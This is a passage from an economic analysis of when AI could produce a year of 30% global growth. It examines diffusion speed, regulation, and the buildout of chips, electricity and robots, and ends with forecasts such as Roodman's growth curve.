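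At the software company, code review became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The company dealt with this mostly by having AI review code too. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and many of those people approved the code without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise, although that is a crude test of quality. A firm can apparently clear this sort of bottleneck within a year if it is willing to let AI check work done by AI.

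Old software and scattered data slow integration. At one company, adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in code repositories started since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Many firms haven't tried to integrate AI. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its small-business programme in August 2026. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of them used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations.

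Before a firm can reorganise its work, managers have to decide who does what, staff have to retrain, and often a lease or contract has to expire or a machine has to need replacing. In medicine, law or transport, the firm may also need a regulator's permission. Some firms never manage any of this, and the gains in output then come only when faster firms take their customers. That can take a very long time. In recent years, firms less than a year old have employed only about 2% of American private-sector workers, and the only hospital in a town may never face a competitor.

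### Delay and slow spread

If all these steps together take every firm exactly six years, the whole gain still arrives at once, but six years after the capability date. If they take between one and eleven years depending on the firm, and six on average, the gain is spread over a decade, which can prevent a growth spike altogether.

Making a third of all costs free could raise output 2.25-fold, which means growth of 31% a year if the gain comes evenly over three years and only 8% if it takes ten. In general, a total gain of *G* gives 30% a year only if it takes no longer than

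$$T = \frac{\ln G}{\ln 1.3}$$

years, which is 3.1 years for a gain of 2.25 and 8.8 years for a gain of ten.

Adoption is rarely even, though. It usually starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Zvi Griliches described this in 1957 for the spread of hybrid corn across American farms, and Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, give the logistic curve that economists have used ever since. If everyone eventually adopts, the share of adopters in year *t* is

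$$F(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(t-m)}},$$

where *m* is the year in which half have adopted and *k* is the speed. A delay raises *m*, and slow spread means a low *k*. Going from 10% to 90% takes ln 81/*k*, or about 4.4/*k* years.

If the logarithm of output rises in step with adoption, growth is fastest when half have adopted, at a continuous rate of

$$\frac{k}{4}\ln G \approx 0.2\,k$$

for a gain of 2.25. A spike needs a continuous rate of 26%, so *k* must be about 1.3. Annual GDP averages the fastest months with slower ones, which raises the requirement to about 1.4. Adoption would then go from 10% to 90% in just over three years.

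One can also read the curve as the distribution of firms' adoption dates, weighted by firm size. At *k* = 1.4, the standard deviation of those dates is 1.3 years. So every firm could take a decade to put capable AI to use and growth could still spike, as long as most firms finished within a year or two of each other. A nationwide ban on AI that ended on a single day might make a spike more likely, because AI would keep improving during the ban and firms could all start using it at once afterward.

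A logistic curve fits the number of firms that have adopted a technology better than it fits how much they use it. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito find in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies don't spread logistically when intensity of use is included. The required speed is therefore a rough guide, and it probably makes a spike look easier than it is, because most firms start by using a new technology for very little.

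### Electricity, computers and the J-curve

Electric power in factories is the best-known case of a technology that took decades to raise productivity much. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) compared it with computers, which had so far done puzzlingly little for productivity. Thomas Edison introduced central power stations for lighting in 1881. According to David's *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), electric motors provided less than 0.5% of the mechanical power in American factories at the end of the 1880s, about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904. Their share passed half around 1920, and Devine (1983) puts it at about 78% in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used one. Between 1899 and 1929, the share's logistic growth rate, *k*, was about 0.14 a year, a tenth of what a spike would need.

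David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, attribute most of the delay in electricity's productivity gains to existing factories. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power to the machines. Owners at first used electric motors to turn sections of the same shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Engineers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in light single-storey buildings that didn't have to support heavy shafts. But it rarely paid to scrap a working factory, so these changes mostly had to wait until new factories were built.

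Factories also had to wait for cheap power, which came after about 1914, when large regional utilities had replaced many small local ones. Total factor productivity in manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright attribute part of this increase to the end of mass immigration, which made labour expensive and pushed employers to use it better. In the private economy as a whole, productivity rose by about 22% over the decade, or 2% a year, so even this famous delayed payoff did not produce a spike in overall growth.

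These lags are measured from the invention, whereas the deployment lag for AI starts only at the capability date. Electricity was far from that stage in 1881. David dates the main technical components of a universal supply system to about 1902 or 1903. Motors reached half of factory power about 17 years after that, less than half the time it took from 1881. Much of what looks like slow adoption in the historical record was time when the technology wasn't yet good or cheap enough for most buyers.

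Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. Fink and colleagues extended the work to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years, which fell from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those since 2000. These figures measure when a country starts to use a technology, and it takes more years to spread within the country. Developing economies also end up using a technology only about 53% as intensively as advanced ones. This makes 30% growth harder to reach for the whole world than for the United States. However, the averages probably give small, poor countries far more weight than their share of world output.

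Official statistics can also miss a new technology's early gains while companies prepare to use it. If a company moves ten of its hundred employees from serving customers to redesigning how the company works, its measured productivity falls, even if the redesign is worth more than the lost sales. National accounts miss most investment of this kind. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) estimates that including it would put American total factor productivity 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The 2021 version explains that official figures understate productivity growth while firms are investing and overstate it later, when the investment raises output, so measured productivity follows a J-shaped curve.

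Between 2004 and 2017, the omission lowered measured growth by only about 0.3 percentage points a year. If firms reorganised ten times as intensively before a growth spike, statisticians might miss three points of growth. An economy growing by 32% could then be recorded as growing by 29%. The J-curve could therefore delay the first officially recorded year of 30% growth by a year or so, but not by much more.

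### How far AI had spread by late 2026

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they use AI. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% did between December 2025 and early May 2026. Newer Census figures, reported by the healthcare consultancy Kent Applied in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% around the start of October 2026. Use is higher among large firms, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) calculates from the same survey, in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that weighting firms by employment raised the figure for last winter from 18% to 32%.

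The series is short because the Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025. It used to ask about AI in "producing goods or services" and now asks about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). On the old question, the share rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. The levels from the two questions aren't comparable, but the speeds roughly are, and both are *k* ≈ 0.5.

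Other surveys give much higher numbers because they count different things. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses in a series based on customers of Ramp, a corporate-card company, paid for an AI product by September. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey in which about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025, more than twice the share of firms using AI in Census Bureau data at the time. Part of the gap arises because a big firm counts as one firm but employs many people, and because some employees use AI even when their employer has not adopted it.

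Texas Border Business's *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026) reports a survey by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, which found that 66% of small businesses used AI in 2026, up from 23% in 2023. The table converts these trends into adoption speeds and shows how fast the economy would grow in its best year if a technology that raised output 2.25-fold spread at each speed.

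| What spread | Period | *k* | Time from 10% to 90% | Growth in the best year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in US factories | 1899–1929 | 0.14 | 31 years | 3% |
| AI in US firms, old question | 2024–2025 | 0.5 | 9 years | 11% |
| AI in US firms, new question | 2025–2026 | 0.5 | 9 years | 11% |
| AI in small US businesses, Chamber of Commerce survey | 2023–2026 | 0.6 | 7 years | 13% |
| Needed for a spike | | 1.4 | 3 years | 30% |

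AI is spreading several times as fast as electric motors did, but less than half as fast as a spike would need. A large enough gain could make up for this, since at *k* = 0.5 a technology that raised output about eightfold would still produce a year of 30% growth. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, an eightfold gain requires eliminating about two-thirds of all costs, so robots would have to do much of the physical work. Slow spread is therefore a strong reason to doubt that cognitive automation alone would cause a spike, but a much weaker reason to doubt that nearly full automation would.

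The table assumes that a firm gets the whole gain as soon as it adopts AI, which is clearly false today. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of firms used AI, but the executives used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years.

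Even in software, where AI has changed work most, much of the gain is lost before it reaches customers. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with similar developers a year earlier. Using all the generations of AI coding tools together raised commits (saved sets of changes to code) by 180%, the number of projects people worked on by 50%, and releases (finished versions) by only 30%. More new apps appeared in four large app stores, but total use of new apps did not rise.

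Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap between commits and releases to human work at the later stages, such as reviewing code and launching products. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and that work, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. But a fixed elasticity is hard to distinguish from slow adjustment with only a few years of data. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI took over much of the reviewing within months, so some of the gap may close as other firms do the same. The GitHub data leave out most software that companies write for their own use, and both studies measure the quantity of software but not its value.

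### The case that AI will spread faster

Factories mostly had to wait for new buildings to get the full benefit of electric motors, whereas AI runs on computers that firms already have. Once a firm has connected one model to its records and trained its staff, it can switch to a better model in days or weeks, so it can do much of the preparation before AI is fully capable. If AI use in American firms kept spreading at its 2026 speed, it would reach 90% around 2033. An AI that could do nearly all desk work in 2035 would then arrive in firms that had used weaker versions for years.

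The later AI becomes fully capable, the less time organisations will probably need to put it to use. If it became fully capable in 2030, most firms would be unprepared and might need five years or more to catch up, while in 2040 they might need only one or two. The possible dates for a first year of 30% growth are therefore closer together than the possible dates for full capability.

AI could also do the work of installing itself. If it can do any remote job, it can replace the programmers and consultants who connect a firm's systems, move its data and test the result. Firms may now wait months for these people. But AI can't shorten every step. A firm still needs a year or more to find out whether a hiring decision was good, and its board may take as long as it does now to agree on a reorganisation.

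New firms have the least to unlearn, so they can design their work around AI from the start, as the owners of new factories did with motors in the 1920s. The larger gains in newer code at the company He and colleagues studied suggest a similar advantage. New firms could also grow much faster than they do now if they could copy their AI workers instead of recruiting people. This would matter most in services where a customer can switch providers in an afternoon, such as bookkeeping or translation. A new airline or hospital would still need aircraft, buildings and permits.

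Critics made a similar claim about computers, telling David that they were spreading too fast for a useful comparison with electricity. He replied that motors driving individual machines and tools had increased their share of factory power by 26.2% a year between 1899 and 1914, while computers had increased their share of the services of business equipment by 26.4% a year between 1979 and 1997. These figures somewhat overstate the similarity, because the last five years of the computer series are extrapolated and computers spread faster than electricity when electrification is measured more broadly. Still, computers also improved very quickly, and the economy took decades to make full use of them.

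AI that could do nearly all paid work would also be able to reorganise companies and do the work of the people who install it, which computers couldn't. This is the best reason to expect organisations to adopt it faster than they adopted earlier technologies. Even Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, predicts in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that the technology will get extremely good but will spread through the economy more slowly than people think.

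For desk work outside the regulated professions, a delay of one to five years after the capability date seems plausible, followed by three to eight years for use to rise from 10% to 90%. A gain of 2.25 would produce a year of 30% growth only at the fastest end of that range. If robots could also do most physical work, nearly the whole range would be fast enough, provided factories could build them in time.

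### Licences, liability and public resistance

About a fifth of employed Americans hold an occupational licence. The law reserves tasks such as prescribing drugs or representing a client in court for licence holders, even if a machine could do them better. American states have begun to change these rules in opposite directions. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy, and in January 2026 Utah began a trial in which an AI renews some prescriptions without a doctor.

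Fifty states deciding one at a time whether to allow AI slow its spread as well as delay its start. Texas Border Business reports a Chamber of Commerce survey in which six in ten small businesses worried about the legal costs of differing state laws on privacy and AI. The Chamber has an interest in that result, but a small firm would plausibly rather wait than hire a lawyer for each state.

Liability can discourage firms from using AI even where no law forbids it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about a refund. Firms can insure against such mistakes, but insurers set prices from past losses, and a new kind of AI has no record of losses. So firms wait partly for others to use the AI first and build up that record.

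Workers can also resist automation. Dockworkers on the American east and gulf coasts won a contract in 2025 that rules out fully automated terminals until 2030. Few other workers have that much power over the economy. But resistance to AI has hardly been tested, because few people have lost their jobs to it so far. Adopting AI fast enough for 30% growth would displace tens of millions of workers within a few years, and voters might well demand that governments slow adoption.

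Legal limits can also reduce the size of the gain. If the law permanently reserved a third of cognitive work for humans, AI would eliminate 22% of all costs instead of 33%, and the gain would fall from 2.25 to about 1.65. For a year of 30% growth, firms would then have to realise the whole gain in less than two years.

The law more often requires a person to approve a machine's work than forbids using the machine. This may slow adoption less than it appears to. Reviewers at the company in He and colleagues' study coped with twice as much code largely by approving more of it without comment, and a doctor with 200 AI-written prescriptions to sign might do the same. Courts could prevent this by holding the doctor responsible for each prescription, but then the doctor's attention would again limit how many could be approved.

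### Competition between countries

A country that restricts AI gives up growth that its rivals may get. If one country's economy grew by 30% a year and another's by 3%, the first would double in size relative to the second in about three years. Governments would struggle to ignore that for long, especially if they saw a neighbour as a military threat. People and firms would also get around the rules by buying accounting, design or medical advice from abroad.

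Yet countries have kept costly restrictions for decades. American farmers began planting genetically modified crops in 1996, but farmers in the European Union still grow almost none. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, while China was building dozens. Rich countries still limit who may practise medicine, although patients would save money if foreign doctors could treat them freely. But these rules cost at most a few percent of national income, which is small compared with falling behind by half in three years.

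This pressure becomes overwhelming only after some large country has started to grow very fast, so it can't explain why the first such country would let AI spread. That country would have to act on a forecast, or out of fear that a rival was about to let AI spread first. Rivalry between the United States and China might be enough, and their governments could find it easier to loosen rules for factories, laboratories and armies than for doctors and schools. A growth spike that came mostly from machines building machines might not require doctors and schools to adopt AI at first.

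Rapid growth in one permissive country wouldn't be enough to raise world output by 30% in a year. The United States and China together produce a little over two-fifths of world output at market exchange rates. If everyone else kept growing at 3%, both would have to grow by about two-thirds in the same year. More likely, other countries would have to loosen their own rules first, after watching the leaders pull ahead for a few years. The first country could therefore easily reach 30% growth in the late 2030s and the world as a whole only in the 2040s.

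## How fast chips, power plants and robots can be built

If every firm wanted AI workers at once and every government allowed them, copying the software would cost almost nothing, but each copy would need chips and electricity, and most physical work would need robots. Until producers could supply more of these, the extra demand would mainly raise prices, not real GDP. Binder (2026), a researcher at Coefficient Giving, expects such a period in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, with investors outbidding everyone else for machinery and construction workers. He thinks a fully automated economy could eventually double its output about every year. The date of a growth spike depends partly on how long the initial shortages last.

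### Chips for 1.7 billion workers

Raising world output by 30% in a year through extra labour alone would take the equivalent of about 1.7 billion more workers. All of them, including those operating robots, would need computing power, but nobody knows how much. The usual estimate for a human brain, 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, comes from Joseph Carlsmith in 2020. Binder's post *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* uses this figure and gives a plausible range spanning a factor of 10,000. A commenter on *Counting AGIs* thinks 10<sup>14</sup> is a better guess.

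People work about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so a chip that runs nonstop needs only 23% of that speed for each worker it replaces. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips in H100-equivalents, based on their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic relative to Nvidia's H100. The H100 peaks at about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, but chips rarely reach their peak. If they average a third of it, one H100-equivalent can do the work of about three people, and replacing 1.7 billion workers would take about 590 million H100-equivalents.

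According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the world had more than 15 million in January 2026. Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November on the figures in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so the stock at the end of 2026 should be about 40 million. If it keeps growing at that pace, the time needed is

$$t = \frac{\ln(\text{required stock}/\text{present stock})}{\ln(\text{growth factor})} = \frac{\ln(590/40)}{\ln 2.6} \approx 2.8 \text{ years}.$$

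The table repeats this calculation for needs ten times smaller and ten times larger. It uses an assumed 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent. That is between the 0.7 kilowatts implied by The Decoder's total of 10 gigawatts and the 1.6 kilowatts implied by Epoch AI's figures for the largest data centre it knew of. World electricity generation averages about 3,500 gigawatts.

| Operations a second per worker | H100-equivalents needed | Years from the end of 2026 | Power at today's efficiency | Share of world electricity |
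|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>14</sup> | 59 million | 0.4 | 59 GW | 2% |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 590 million | 2.8 | 590 GW | 17% |
| 10<sup>16</sup> | 5.9 billion | 5.2 | 5,900 GW | 170% |

A tenfold error moves the date by only 2.4 years, as long as the growth continues. In the last row, the growth couldn't continue without far more efficient chips or software, because the chips would otherwise use more electricity than the world produces.

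The middle row may even overstate the wait. Milkweed's *Compute as People* estimates from the prices of AI services that half an hour on an H100 replaces an hour of expert work. One chip would then do the work of nearly nine people, and the wait would fall to 1.7 years. But this estimate covers only tasks that models could already do, and the others may take much more computation.

Better software also keeps reducing the computing power needed per worker. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, far faster than the cost of computing power has. If the need per worker started at 10<sup>16</sup> and fell only threefold a year, the stock would be large enough in 2.4 years instead of 5.2.

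The calculation assumes that the chips already exist when AI becomes good enough to use them. If the AI comes first and the chips arrive year by year, the early AI workers raise output before the spike, so growth in each later year is measured from a higher base. With the stock of chips growing 2.6-fold a year, the combined workforce of people and AI first grows by 45% in the year when AI workers go from about 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion. Reaching that point takes about ten months longer.

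### Paying for the chips and making them

Capital costs at the largest data centre are about $50,000 per H100-equivalent, while Binder's server figures imply about $28,000. At current prices, 590 million H100-equivalents would therefore cost $17–30 trillion, or roughly a seventh to a quarter of a year's world output. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to press counts that spring, and not all of that was for AI.

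*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, assumes that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. At that rate, spending would have to grow about 84% a year for capacity to keep growing 2.6-fold a year. Starting from $725 billion, it would reach $4.5 trillion in 2029. The market research firm IDC forecasts just over $1 trillion of AI infrastructure investment that year, up from $318 billion in 2025, according to the chip newsletter *Weekly*.

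Yet the lower forecast would delay the stock reaching 590 million by only a year, from late 2029 to late 2030. IDC's figures imply that spending grows by a third each year, and with better chips, the capacity added each year would still grow about 1.9-fold annually. If spending kept growing by a third each year, the stock would reach 5.9 billion in 2034. Investment could plausibly collapse if AI revenue disappointed for a few years, which would cause a longer delay.

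Quarterly additions of computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 but have grown about 2.5-fold a year since, according to Epoch AI, which also sees weak signs of a further slowdown. Companies can't quickly overcome this by spending more, because memory chips have been scarce since late 2025 and a new memory factory takes two years or more to build and equip. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced processors, broke ground on its first Arizona factory in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and it sold 44 of them in 2024.

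In the comments under *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, a reader argues that chips could be the main bottleneck to rapid growth, perhaps at the economy's fourth doubling if not its first. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so it could build extra capacity early to make up for long lead times. He admits he hasn't looked at the industry in detail. His reply is convincing for an economy that is already automated, where robots could also build the chip factories. Before that, the existing chip industry has to supply the chips for the first billion AI workers, and it has never expanded anywhere near as fast as he describes.

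### Finding the electricity

World electricity generation rose by about 4% in 2024, or roughly 130 gigawatts on average. Supplying an extra 590 gigawatts would take four to five years of such growth, even if all of it went to this. If new chips did a third more work per watt each year, the requirement in late 2029 would fall to about 260 gigawatts, or two years of growth, which would be hard but plausible.

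The larger difficulty is getting the power to the right places. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading AI computer of 2030 will need 9 gigawatts if past trends continue, about as much as nine large nuclear reactors produce. American power projects completed in 2023 typically started operating about five years after requesting a grid connection. A new high-voltage line can take much longer. The developers of SunZia, a line from New Mexico to Arizona, proposed it in 2006 and didn't get all their permits until 2023.

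AI companies can partly avoid the queue by generating their own power. The first Colossus data centre in Memphis was running about four months after work began in 2024, with mobile gas turbines beside it. But turbine makers have orders booked years ahead, so not everyone can do this at once. Solar farms with batteries take a year or two to build after approval.

So if AI became able to do most remote work in 2028, shortages of chips and power would probably limit its use for a few years. If AI reached that point in 2035, the hardware for the middle row of the table would very likely already exist.

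### Robots start from almost nothing

AIs that can do mental work may therefore arrive well before the equipment they need. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) contrasts the world's computing power, which routinely doubles every few years, with the American rail network, which would be a monumental project to double.

Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity, so that pace is weak evidence of how fast output would grow once robots were useful. Factories also made about 570,000 robotic arms, and output of those takes eight years to double.

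Robot prices are unlikely to be the obstacle. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces a person paid $30 an hour would earn back its cost in six weeks. At ten times the price, it would take just over a year.

Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, making demand for them practically unlimited. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although American carmakers could convert an existing plant in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about twenty factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, and only about 40,000 people to build them.

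The scarcest parts are reducers, the gears that let a small fast motor lift a heavy limb. If every suitable reducer in the world went into humanoids, there would be enough for about 500,000 a year. Reducers need micrometre tolerances, which are much looser than the nanometre tolerances of chipmaking, so Denain and Rivière think suppliers could raise output 10- to 30-fold if demand surged. They conclude that a rate of 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable and 5–10 million is plausible, while more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

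Even 10 million robots a year is small next to the world's workforce. Measured by pay, a little over half of American work can't be done remotely. The same share worldwide would be the work of about 2 billion people, and a robot that hardly ever rests could replace about four of them. Suppose robot production reaches 10 million a year three years after the demand shock, then keeps doubling at a steady pace. The table gives the first year in which total physical work, by people and robots together, grows by 30%.

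| Doubling time of robot production | Demand shock at the end of 2027 | Demand shock at the end of 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2033 | 2038 |
| 1 year | 2035 | 2040 |
| 2 years | 2042 | 2047 |
| more than 2.6 years | never | never |

The second column is for comparison, since robots would have to improve extremely fast to do most manual work by the end of 2027. The third is closer to what an optimist might expect, though its timing is slightly too late because robot makers would keep expanding before the shock. If production doubles every year, the spike then falls on the boundary between the late 2030s and the 2040s.

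These dates don't apply to a spike driven mainly by cognitive work, which would need fewer robots. The robots also wouldn't all be humanoids. A self-driving lorry is cheaper than a lorry with a humanoid driver, and an arm bolted to a bench would be enough for some jobs.

### How fast machines could copy themselves

The doubling time depends on how quickly robots and factories can produce more robots and factories. Forethought estimates this from American manufacturing, which produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that rate, factories could reproduce themselves in about two years. Running them at night would offset the cost of replacing human labour, and better management by AI could shorten the time by a factor of two to four.

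The second estimate starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, so it earns back its cost in five months. But that price applies only if the factories already exist. Doubling the number of robots in five months would also require building new factories within weeks, and rushing them would be expensive, so the estimated doubling time rises to one to two years. Forethought then shortens it to about a year because AI would cut the labour cost of building robots.

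Forethought's conclusion for the real world is looser: "a few years, rather than months or decades". That range includes growth rates above and below 30%, since doubling every two years is growth of 41% a year and doubling every three years is only 26%. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years, although people did most of the work of building them.

Binder reaches a similar estimate using far more detailed data. He starts with US government input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. He combines these with data on the equipment each industry uses to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself if machines did all the labour. With American production methods from 2017, the system would double in about a year. If half of output went to uses other than expansion, it would double in 20 months, which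 is growth of about 52% a year.

An economy that gave up fossil fuels at today's costs would grow more slowly, doubling in closer to two years than one. Binder treats this slowdown and the lower reinvestment separately. By a rough calculation, the two together would lengthen the doubling time to about three years, leaving growth just short of 30%. However, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* allows for better production methods and finds doubling times of four to eight months before any output goes to consumers, which would put growth comfortably above 30% again.

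The first doubling also takes longer because today's economy has plenty of shops and offices but too few machine tools. In Binder's model, electricity generation doubles in about four years after full automation (an average of 19% growth a year) and doubles again in another two (41% a year). If GDP kept pace with electricity, its growth would pass 30% around the fourth year, so full automation by about 2035 could bring the first year of 30% growth in the late 2030s. However, machinery would grow faster than electricity and many services more slowly, and Binder declines to convert his results into GDP because prices would change so much.

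Someone who posted a Forethought podcast with Binder remarked that his analyses show such an explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. That seems right, because input-output tables give a maximum growth rate, and whether an economy gets near it depends on people who might prefer to spend their money on consumption rather than investment.

Forethought also describes an earlier boost that needs no robots. AI could direct human workers through a phone and a camera, and displaced office staff could join them. Forethought guesses that workers might become twice as productive, firms might gain another factor of three from better organisation, and the number of manual workers might double, for a total of roughly ten. That total is very uncertain because it multiplies three guesses, and the best firms are productive partly because of equipment that others don't have. But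 even a small part of that gain could bring a growth spike forward if firms reorganised quickly enough.

### Wartime America and industrial China

Governments have expanded production of particular goods much faster than 30% a year. Denain and Rivière calculate that during the Second World War, the growth of American fighter plane output rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold a year, and the growth of tank output from 2.57-fold to 4.47-fold. Much of this came from car factories that stopped making cars. There was almost no existing industry to convert to synthetic rubber, so production took four years to build up even with government funding.

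The American economy grew by only about 19% in its best year of the Second World War. A country at war can move workers and steel from other uses into building tanks, but this raises GDP only if the tanks are worth more than what the workers and steel would otherwise have produced. Robot production could likewise double every few months for years before total output grew by 30% in a year.

China's build-up is a better comparison for an entire industrial system. Between 2000 and 2010, its steel output rose fivefold, or about 17% a year, and its electricity generation tripled, or about 12% a year. China was investing close to half of its income, and millions of people were leaving farms for factories. In Binder's model, electricity grows by 19% a year from the start, well above China's average.

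An automated economy would have some advantages over China, since it wouldn't need to house and train new workers and its factories could run all night. But China could also buy foreign machines, copy proven designs and sell much of its output abroad, which the world as a whole can't do. These precedents make 30% growth of the whole world look harder than the engineering estimates suggest, and a slow first few years quite likely.

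Chips and factories are in different places, which is another obstacle to a growth spike in a single country. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, against 15% for China. China builds faster and has most of the companies that make cheap robots. Unless they trade, each would first have to build up what the other already has.

### Materials, energy and land

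*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) doubts that growth could reach 30% "on a sustained basis" but expects AI to bring a temporary and possibly dramatic speed-up, which leaves room for one year of 30% growth. The think tank's case rests mostly on diminishing returns, limited demand and fragile institutions. The paper also quotes the historian Ian Morris, who says the world lacks the resources "to produce 30 times as much GDP" in the way it does now. He may well be right, but GDP growing at 30% a year would take thirteen years to increase 30-fold, so this limit need not prevent a single year of such growth.

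Resource needs would still be larger than for a 30% increase alone, because growth would speed up before it reached 30% a year. If output had already doubled by then, the first year of 30% growth would end with an economy 2.6 times the size of today's. Binder's calculations suggest that oil is the resource most likely to run short at about that scale. Building the capital for an economy four times as large as today's with current methods would use up most of the remaining oil reserves. Commenters point out that factories can already turn coal and gas into liquid fuel, and that the economy would need less oil if some of its current uses declined.

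Metals look less worrying. Poorer ores might require two to three times as much equipment per tonne of copper, nickel, lead or zinc, but mining is only about 1% of output. In Binder's model, poorer ores lower a continuous growth rate of 79% a year by about two percentage points. Gold and silver could be harder to supply, since one commenter calculated that extracting today's quantities from ordinary rock would cost more than the whole economy produces.

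Land is not a tight limit either. A solar farm in a sunny place generates an average of about 10 watts per square metre, so doubling the world's electricity generation with solar power alone would take about 350,000 square kilometres. That is roughly the area of Germany, or 0.25% of the world's land.

The Foundation for American Innovation also asks who would buy all this output. It argues that if owners of capital spent their income only on more capital, they would end up with something like China's empty apartment blocks. But Binder estimates that giving everyone a wealthy American's standard of living would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is ample unmet need for one year of 30% growth, provided the people with those needs also get the income to buy what is produced.

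### Permits and building times

Slow construction lowers the growth rate as well as postponing it, because steel and machines in a half-built factory produce nothing. In the simplest model, where each investment starts to produce after τ years, growth falls from a continuous rate *r* to the *g* that solves

$$g = r\,e^{-g\tau}.$$

If output would otherwise double every 20 months, *r* is about 0.42, and a lag of 1.8 years would bring growth below 30%. Builders spend their money gradually, so the average lag is about half the construction time. An average construction time of three and a half years would therefore be too long for 30% growth, while the six to nine months that Denain and Rivière report for Chinese factories would slow growth only a little.

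Waiting for a permit ties up little capital, and a firm can apply years before it wants to build. Permits would therefore delay the first wave of factories and power lines more than the later ones. How quickly governments approve projects also depends on political will. Germany opened its first terminal for imported liquefied gas in December 2022, about 200 days after construction started, because losing Russian gas had made it urgent. Governments that feared falling behind in AI might hurry similarly, but the German terminal was a single project, and 30% growth would need thousands at once.

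## What forecasters, economists and markets say about the date

Few people have published a date for the first year of 30% growth. Many more have forecast something related, such as when AI that could cause it will arrive, or how much the American economy will grow over five years. Inferring a date from these forecasts takes care, and several of them contradict each other.

### Roodman's curve

The best-known early date comes from David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, who in 2020 fitted one curve to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. Growth had tended to rise with the size of the economy. His explanation, in an article for Open Philanthropy, is that a larger economy has more capacity to innovate and can therefore double faster the next time. Apart from random shocks, growth in his model is

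$$g = a\,Y^{0.55},$$

where *Y* is world output and *a* is a constant, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half. The model gave a 50% chance that world growth would reach 30% a year by 2043.

That date depends on growth returning quickly to the curve. Without the random shocks, getting from a growth rate of $g_0$ to one of $g_1$ takes

$$t = \frac{1}{0.55}\left(\frac{1}{g_0} - \frac{1}{g_1}\right)$$

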